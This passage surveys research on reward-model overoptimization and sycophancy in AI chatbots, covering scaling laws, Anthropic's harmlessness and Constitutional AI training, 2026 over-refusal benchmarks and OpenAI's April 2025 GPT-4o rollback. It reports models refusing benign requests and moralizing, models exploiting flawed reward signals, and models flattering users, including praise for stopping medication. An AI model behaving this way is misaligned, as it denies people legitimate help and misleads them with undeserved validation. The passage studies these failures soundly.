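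Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because it slows the gain without reversing it, as in Garrabrant's bell-curve case. If quality and error vary equally, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a measure in extreme cases. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

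### What shifted the peak and what didn't

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved results substantially, whereas going over the same ones four times brought no improvement.

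Policy size had little effect on overoptimization, though the comparison covered only two sizes. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers thought their models were too weak to game a proxy deliberately, and warned that the laws might fail for models that could. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, so the exact curves should not be assumed to hold for them.

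Developers can also collect fresh labels during training and fit a new reward model to them. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add across rounds, splitting a reinforcement learning run into *k* equal rounds raises the final gold score by *b* *d* log *k*. Gao and colleagues calculated this benefit but didn't test it, and it must stop growing at some point because the fitted formula fails at very short distances.

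For a given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty, the standard safeguard, raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. Its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

Later experiments make the KL penalty look more useful. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an unpenalized run will overshoot the peak if nobody stops it in time. Other methods may do better still. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that penalizing steep gradients during training beat the KL penalty, by the widest margin when the reward model was weak.

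As of 2026, Lambert's textbook still describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped it, but they score answers by fixed rules, which leaves less room for a learned model's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty score but doesn't correct the score.

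### The same pattern without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and related methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two of its relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, this win rate generally rose and then fell. With weak penalties, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined most, while the largest hardly declined at all when trained with IPO.

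The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well, so the results support a rise and then a fall in win rate more than they support any particular equation.

This happens partly because comparisons provide no information about responses that nobody compared. Suppose one rater prefers the frank answer about the birthday dinner, another prefers the soothing one, and the starting policy gives both equally often. DPO then requires only that the two answers remain equally likely. A policy that gives each answer half the time meets this requirement, but so does one that rarely gives either and nearly always gives a third answer that neither rater has seen.

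A rise followed by a fall is one of four patterns that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes for true quality as selection on an imperfect score grows stronger. Quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

### When a few responses have enormous errors

The KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy close to its starting point can't exploit the reward model very much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this assumption fails if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policies can then get arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, those policies may be no better than the starting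 one.

Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy that behaved normally 99% of the time and gave a response with a reward above 1,000 the other 1% would raise its average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gave a response with a reward above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the average would rise by the same amount, but the KL divergence would be about 0.002. If rewards followed a standard bell curve, a KL divergence of 0.002 could raise the average by only about 0.07.

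Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. The best high-reward token sequence their search found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 and raise the reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every sequence, but later work gives little reason to doubt their finding. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed, and its experiments needed artificially added heavy tails.

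Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes expected quality grow without bound. But the gold scores of 2022 fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are linked, so that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case of this kind, in which the worst options have the largest errors and maximizing the measure drives the true goal to its minimum. This case resembles Yudkowsky's example of losing actions with noisy estimates.

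### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

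$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The data set a ceiling because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and a policy that learns only from them can't do better than pick the best of these. The highest of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws.

The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that divergence from about 7 to about 13 and the ceiling on the gain by only 37%. A developer who allows much more divergence risks optimizing for the reward model's mistakes.

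To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gold score did grow roughly with the square root of log *M*, even when noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments covered best-of-*n* sampling and an idealized reweighting of sampled responses, but no trained policies or human raters.

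### Why the curves don't settle the moral case

In every experiment with a gold model, that model stands in for the raters, so the curves can measure reward-model error but not rater error, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In the riddle example, the winning answer out of 30,000 draws described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's 0.48, so it counted as an improvement in the experiment.

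Suppose the gold model had the raters' mild taste for flattery from the earlier worked example, and the proxy copied the gold model perfectly. As optimization made flattery nearly universal, the gold score would keep rising, and a researcher watching the curve would see no overoptimization. With an imperfect proxy, the gold score might eventually fall, but stopping at its peak would produce the advice the raters liked most, which isn't the best advice. Larger reward models and more comparisons would make the problem worse if they allowed more optimization toward what the raters wrongly liked.

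Using real people doesn't remove the difficulty if the same kind of people train the model and judge it. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers did both, and the win rate rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt did both instead, the win rate didn't fall. Dubois and colleagues suggest that people's inconsistent choices made the reward model worse. But a judge can be consistent and still wrong, in which case a win rate that doesn't fall would be falsely reassuring.

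Researchers found rater error in the early work on summaries by checking the raters' choices against their own. An earlier project had produced summaries that its raters scored highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, until the raters agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. They doubted that this would work for questions on which people disagree about what a model should do. For those questions, they wrote, researchers' own labels are probably not a suitable gold standard, and the people a model affects should help define good behavior.

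## Anthropic's harmlessness training in 2022

People disagree about how a model should handle harm. When Anthropic first trained assistants to avoid it, the researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes two separate collections of comparisons. For helpfulness, workers asked a model for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. This practice is called red-teaming. The researchers trained a reward model on both collections, using the reply the worker had not picked as the better one in the red-teaming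 comparisons.

### Therapy for every complaint

Early in the project, many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Such a policy would probably have recommended counseling to the woman who cancelled on her friend, without telling her whether she owed an apology.

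To find the cause, Bai and colleagues compared the reward model's scores for the policy's replies with its scores for the replies that workers had judged. The policy scored within the usual range on ordinary requests for help. On red-teaming prompts, it scored in the upper tail, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

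A policy can easily get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that" to anything risky, which only requires recognizing risky requests. Helping people takes much more skill. The two goals also conflict. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply.

The KL penalty barely constrained the policy. In the runs that the paper documents, its weight was 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000 in the convention used earlier. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 between two replies means that raters prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. The strength of optimization therefore depended almost entirely on how long training ran.

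More data of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on. Bai and colleagues were getting stock responses, but they wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. They called this model a "hostage negotiator".

Anthropic's data could hardly teach models what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like, because workers had chosen the more harmful reply. Suppose one reply explains how to pick a neighbor's lock and the other curtly refuses. The worker chooses the instructions as more harmful, and the reward model learns that refusing is better, but not whether a patient explanation would have been better still. The chosen reply also became part of the conversation, so each choice tended to make the conversation worse, and after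 the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated answer might look like.

The researchers collected the data this way because they wanted workers to explore the models' weaknesses fully, and because some workers in early trials got confused when they had to provoke harm while selecting the least harmful reply. As a partial fix, the researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They planned to have workers pick the best reply in future. A later model still showed traces of the problem. When a user asked who the most beautiful person was, it replied that it had no criteria for deciding and no opinions on subjective matters.

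Much of the fault lies with the developers' question rather than with the workers. It asked only which reply was more harmful, which left out most of what makes a reply good, and a flat refusal really is less harmful than instructions for a burglary. The workers also couldn't have noticed the repetition. Advice to see a therapist can be kind in a single conversation, and only someone who reads many conversations will see that every user gets it. Some of the fault may lie with the reward model, whose scores were unreliable near the edge of its training data.

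The judgments were also noisy. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the earlier work on summaries. When the researchers reviewed the data, about 20 workers had supplied some 80% of it. Bai and colleagues describe the therapy responses informally, without counting them or comparing the policies with a model trained by imitation, so the episode illustrates the mechanism but is only a weak test of it.

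### Replacing the harm raters with written principles

That December, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) described an attempt to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. The earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and one objectionable message could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attributed this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies. Their new method replaced human judgments of harm with a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and kept human judgments only for helpfulness.

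In the first of two training stages, the researchers gave red-teaming prompts to a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had it criticize its own reply using a principle drawn at random from sixteen, and rewrite the reply to remove the harm. The new reply warned that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. They ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each of about 183,000 prompts. They then trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten replies, along with helpful replies to ordinary requests. They called the result SL-CAI, where SL stands for supervised learning.

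In the second stage, SL-CAI wrote two replies to each red-teaming prompt, and another language model judged which reply better fit a randomly drawn principle. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments and on about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then used the reward model to train SL-CAI by reinforcement learning, and called the result RL-CAI. In one version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing.

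Even the imitation stage could produce preachy replies. One prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first rewrite called stealing unethical and mentioned food banks. In its next critique, the model called this reply perfect, but in the one after that it recommended stronger discouragement, and the reply was revised to end with a plea not to commit a crime. Across many prompts, reward models trained on human comparisons gave successive rewrites higher scores for harmlessness and lower scores for helpfulness. A model trained to copy such rewrites may start out with some of their tone.

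### Stock phrases without human judges of harm

With too much reinforcement learning, RL-CAI became too harsh toward people who wrote harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to them. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, an over-trained model correctly answered that the idea is completely false. It then reassured the user that it was normal to wonder, added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offered to listen.

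No human compared RL-CAI's replies for harm, so harm raters' taste for comforting phrases can't have been the direct cause. Human tastes could still have influenced RL-CAI through the judge, which was trained on human-written text, or through the helpfulness comparisons.

RL-CAI also recommended therapy in a sample that Bai and colleagues published to compare it with the older kind of model. A user had asked whether you can trust Asians. The human-feedback model declined to respond. RL-CAI explained that the question implied harmful stereotypes and encouraged the user to seek therapy if they struggled with these issues. This kind of advice evidently can arise without crowdworkers, when training pushes hard toward harmlessness with too little penalty for overdoing it.

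The researchers tried several remedies and judged, from reading samples, that these made replies better and more varied. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, for example by instructing the judge to avoid replies that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They also picked one of the sixteen principles at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust than using the same principle every time.

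The other remedies limited how confident the training labels could be. When the judge gave a 60% probability that one reply was less harmful, the researchers trained the reward model to predict 60%. These soft labels worked much better than hard labels, which would have recorded that reply as certainly less harmful. When the judge reasoned step by step, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers clamped them to a narrower range. Clamping them to 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more.

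The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why, since it converts a probability of 99% to a reward gap of about 4.6 and a probability of 60% to a gap of about 0.4. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by more than nine billion in the first case and by about 7.6 in the second. Clamping therefore weakens optimization, although small gaps can still add up along a chain of replies, each scored slightly higher than the last. But clamping doesn't change which reply the judge prefers, so a judge that consistently favors moralizing replies would still train the model to moralize. Of these remedies, only the rewritten principles address that problem.

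### The falling harmlessness rating

For comparison, Bai and colleagues also trained a model on the older human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. How this model changed over time is the best evidence in either paper that those judgments had misdirected training. The researchers saved copies of it as it trained, and crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and chose between their replies. The researchers used these choices to rate the models with chess's Elo system, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

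Late in training, the human-feedback model's harmlessness rating fell. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming increasingly evasive. For these tests, they had told workers to choose a thoughtful, open reply over an evasive one when the two were similarly harmless. The reward model had learned from earlier judgments, collected without that instruction, which probably favored evasion. So training kept pushing the model toward the kind of reply favored in the earlier judgments, and workers following the new instruction came to like the results less. In one published sample of an evasive reply, a user asked about the best career path for a woman, and the human-feedback model apologized and said it was unable to respond.

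A falling harmlessness rating could also mean that a model had become more dangerous. Bai and colleagues think this happened to another model, which they had trained only for helpfulness and whose rating also fell. It was probably growing more willing to help with requests such as how to make anthrax. But a separate measure is evidence against this explanation for the human-feedback model. The researchers had trained a language model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful a red-teaming worker would feel at getting something harmful out of a conversation. On 64 test prompts, the human-feedback model became progressively less harmful by this measure. The researchers caution that the scores may be poorly calibrated, since workers differ in how they use the scale.

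This is close to the pattern the argument about approval predicts, but it is not a full test. That would require showing that approval under the old instructions rises with optimization strength, and all the paper's Elo ratings use the new ones. The improving harmfulness score suggests that workers would have kept approving under the old instructions, but that score is a model's prediction.

Quality also has to fall by an independent standard. The new instructions are arguably a better standard than the old ones because workers had to consider openness as well as safety. But the ratings were still quick judgments from crowdworkers, and the researchers had changed the workers along with the instructions. The training comparisons came mainly from workers on MTurk and Upwork, two online labor platforms, while the tests used workers from the firm Surge AI. Some of the mismatch between reward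 and rating could reflect a difference between the two groups.

There is no imitation baseline, because the human-feedback model was trained from a pretrained model without an imitation stage. The nearest substitute is SL-CAI, which was trained on different data. Workers rated the human-feedback model both more harmless and more helpful than SL-CAI, even though they were instructed to disfavor evasive responses.

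Comparing RL-CAI with SL-CAI is cleaner and gives the opposite result. RL-CAI began as SL-CAI, so the second stage of training accounts for the difference between them. Workers rated RL-CAI significantly more harmless than both SL-CAI and the models trained on human feedback, and the researchers found it virtually never evasive. In this case, optimizing for the approval of a machine judge with written principles worked better than imitation alone.

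The test's instructions may have made RL-CAI look better than it was. Workers were told to favor replies that explained the nature of the harm, which RL-CAI tended to do at length. Replies that scold the user usually explain the harm too, so workers may have rewarded some of the preaching that the researchers were trying to remove.

### Preachiness and needless refusal in 2026

Researchers now call a model's tendency to reject harmless requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model may refuse because the request resembles a question about violence.

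How often models refuse safe prompts depends heavily on the prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. They refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection. Many of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks some of them, so they are weak evidence of what the model itself learned from anyone's approval.

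Developers' decisions about particular subjects also matter. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign biology research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though these figures come from only 12 prompts with five trials each. With the same standard wording, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the whole set, benign or not. Such extreme caution probably reflects how Anthropic chose to handle biology, since the other models show that training a chatbot doesn't inevitably produce it.

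Anthropic's own accounts are more favorable, at least for the models without their classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, puts the model's rate of refusing benign requests among the lowest of any recent model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers still block some benign uses, which Anthropic accepts as a deliberate safety margin.

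Refusal rates can miss preaching, because a reply may give moral advice instead of an answer without explicitly refusing. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) addresses this by instructing human evaluators to count off-target ethical advice as a refusal.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the tone of refusals by giving 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classifying how they refused. The models gave ethical reasons for 70% of their refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 92%. GPT-4o and two Llama models, all released earlier than the rest, mostly refused without giving a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 0% to 4%.

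Since these prompts were harmful, refusing was often justified and some disapproval was fitting. In 39% of refusals the model also offered a safer alternative, which is close to the hostage-negotiator behavior Anthropic's researchers had wanted. But about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm condemned the request, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. And when a user asked where to stab someone to paralyze them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional. Li and colleagues leave open whether the decline in apologies is a design choice or a side effect of other training. They also didn't test how users react to the tone.

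Anthropic tracks a similar fault, which it calls "wet blanket" responses, in which the model's tone is excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports slightly more of these responses than for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and much less sycophancy. The two changes may be connected, since a model that learns to stop flattering people who are in the wrong could also start lecturing people who have done nothing wrong, but they could equally be a coincidence.

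## Siding with the user in personal conflicts

When users ask a chatbot about a quarrel, it usually has only their side of the story. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, or standard test, of how often models give users undeserved reassurance. Two of its four datasets draw on posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole.

The researchers start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They consider a model sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much. Besides moral sycophancy, the model may comfort the user (validation), hedge (indirectness), or accept the user's description of events without question (framing).

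### Hearing the same quarrel from both sides

One test used 2,000 posts that the forum answered with "You're the Asshole", its verdict against the poster. Eleven models replied to each post, GPT-4o labeled the replies, and the researchers compared them with the top-voted human comments. One poster had been deceiving a girlfriend of two years by pretending to be broke and unemployed. GPT-4o cleared the poster and attributed the deception to "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. On average, the models validated the poster 50 percentage points more often than the commenters did and avoided giving clear guidance 57 points more often. The exception, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, validated posters about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often.

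A model might disagree with the forum because it flatters the user, but it might also have learned different moral standards. To separate these explanations, Cheng, Yu and colleagues built the 1,591 pairs of posts that Yang and colleagues later used. They started with posts whose writers the forum had cleared. GPT-4o kept those in which the other person was clearly at fault and retold each story from that person's side. The models then had to answer every post with either "at fault" or "not at fault".

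In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has told her "you know nothing". In the retelling, the parent asks about having called the daughter "young and stupid" during an argument over birth control. GPT-4o cleared both of them, while Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the parent. A model that put duty to parents first might blame the daughter and clear the parent, which would be consistent even though it disagrees with the forum. If exactly one of the two is at fault, a model that clears both has made a mistake, whichever verdict is wrong.

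The eleven models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs on average. If one party was at fault in every conflict, each of those pairs contains at least one wrong verdict, so at least 24% of all the verdicts were wrong. The table gives results for six of the models, and its last two columns come from ordinary replies, without the forced verdict.

| Model | Clears both narrators | Validates both | Accepts both framings |
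|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| Average of all eleven | 48% | 60% | 76% |

A model can reasonably validate both people's feelings, since both can be hurt, but accepting both framings is harder to excuse because the narrators usually describe the same events in conflicting ways. GPT-5 rarely cleared both narrators when it had to give a verdict, but in its ordinary replies it accepted both framings more often than GPT-4o did, which a test that counts only verdicts would miss. The figures cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

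The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about models. Cheng, Yu and colleagues assume that a person would side with only one party, but the forum voted only on the original posts. Readers who saw just the retelling might sometimes find its narrator not at fault too. The paper did measure people's replies to 3,027 general requests for advice. People validated the asker in 22% of replies, compared with 72% for the models, and avoided clear guidance in 21%, compared with 84% for the models.

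Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retellings had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Some retellings may also end with a question about the wrong person, because GPT-4o was instructed to change "Am I the asshole" to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" If a retelling ended that way, a verdict of "not the asshole" could refer to the original poster and would then agree with the first verdict. The question in the retelling about the daughter is about its own narrator, so this problem doesn't affect every pair.

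### What people make of flattering advice

These results don't explain why models take the user's side. If training for approval is responsible, people should give high ratings to advice that takes their side, even when it is bad. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

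In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The forum had blamed the poster in each case, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement, in points on a seven-point scale.

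| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who read endorsing replies also had more trust in the adviser, including in its integrity. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The endorsing replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

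A warm, humanlike tone did not change how far the replies shifted people's judgments of themselves. Telling participants that a person had written the reply also made no difference to this shift, although they rated the reply higher when they believed a person wrote it. Participants often described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair", so many apparently did not notice the flattery.

Participants in the imagined dilemmas made a rater error by the standard of the forum's verdict, because they gave higher marks to the worse advice. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some of the endorsement may have been deserved.

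Both kinds of experiment also compared endorsement only with disapproval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference for endorsement could therefore be a dislike of criticism, which would be reasonable in people who had done little wrong. The experiments don't show that people would choose flattery over a frank but very tactful answer, the kind that strong optimization could favor in the earlier example.

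Even a modest difference in ratings could matter in training. The published confidence interval for the real conflicts implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant from the endorsed group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the criticized group about 59% of the time. If raters comparing two replies chose the flattering one at that rate, optimization at β = 5 in the simplified model used earlier would raise flattery from 20% of answers to about 60%. This conversion is rough because each participant rated only one adviser and didn't compare two.

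### Whether training comparisons reward it

Researchers can look for the same preference in the comparisons that developers use to train models. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM. Validation appeared in 38% of preferred responses and 33% of rejected ones, and indirect language in 58% and 54%. In 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, validation was rare in both groups, but 47% of preferred responses and 41% of rejected ones were indirect. Acceptance of the user's framing didn't differ significantly between preferred and rejected responses in either analysis.

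These differences are small. Raters preferred validating responses somewhat more often, but the validation may have been deserved. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so part of the first result isn't about human raters.

In the study introduced earlier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined whether users deserved agreement. They used a language model to grade 41,783 instances from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. The grader labeled each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows the margin, in percentage points, by which raters favored the more agreeable response, calculated as before.

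| Type of claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Raters favored agreement with the user by similar overall margins in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. In HH-RLHF, they favored it mostly when the user had a point, and the margin fell to 3.4 points on invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, the margin was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. A developer who checked only the overall margin would think HH-RLHF is the riskier dataset, but Chatbot Arena is probably worse on moral advice.

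Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role may explain some of this. Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions and pick the answer they like better, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Community Alignment's annotators worked on a project about differences in values, which may have encouraged them to judge advice as an outsider would.

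Some of the detailed results fit this explanation. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin toward agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People may want reassurance most when a lot depends on their being right, while a paid stand-in is freer to worry about bad advice. The user's request also seems to matter. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, they favored the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

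But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rater's role. And in the *Science* experiments, participants who only imagined being in a stranger's dilemma still preferred endorsement, so playing a part doesn't reliably protect raters from the bias.

The figures for invalid moral claims are also less precise than they look. The grader classed a whole conversation by its worst claim, and a conversation could cover several subjects. A user who made a reasonable moral point alongside a false factual one could count as having made an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only categories with more than 100 comparisons. In a category near that minimum, chance could easily move the margin by 15 points, which is too much to distinguish +3.4 from −2.3. When they had two other models grade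 the comparisons, the overall margins stayed positive in all three datasets, but any two graders agreed on which response was more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time.

Even if most users in a dataset deserve validation, a model trained on the data could learn that agreement is rewarded and also agree with users who are wrong. The audit couldn't test this because it covered only the labels and didn't involve training a model on them.

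### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran something like that test by accident when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the new version on April 25, 2025, and users soon shared examples of its extravagant praise. CNN (2025) described a user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, in an invented version of the trolley problem. ChatGPT replied that this was "not 'wrong'" but "just revealing". When another user reported stopping prescribed medication and beginning a spiritual journey, it replied, "I am so proud of you." *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, adds that the chatbot had apparently praised a user for getting angry at someone who asked for directions.

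OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. OpenAI trains its models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

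The new version did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when users like the model.

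The episode resembles the predicted failure in an important way. A developer gave more weight to users' immediate approval, and a trial confirmed that users approved, but the developer and much of the public judged that the model had become worse. The users rating the answers were also the ones asking for advice, so they had a personal stake in what the model said, as a Chatbot Arena voter with a real quarrel does.

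It is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. Memory is a plausible alternative or contributing cause. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, and when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The public examples are screenshots that users chose to share, and at least one was plainly a joke. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, and nobody published how often the updated model gave bad moral advice.

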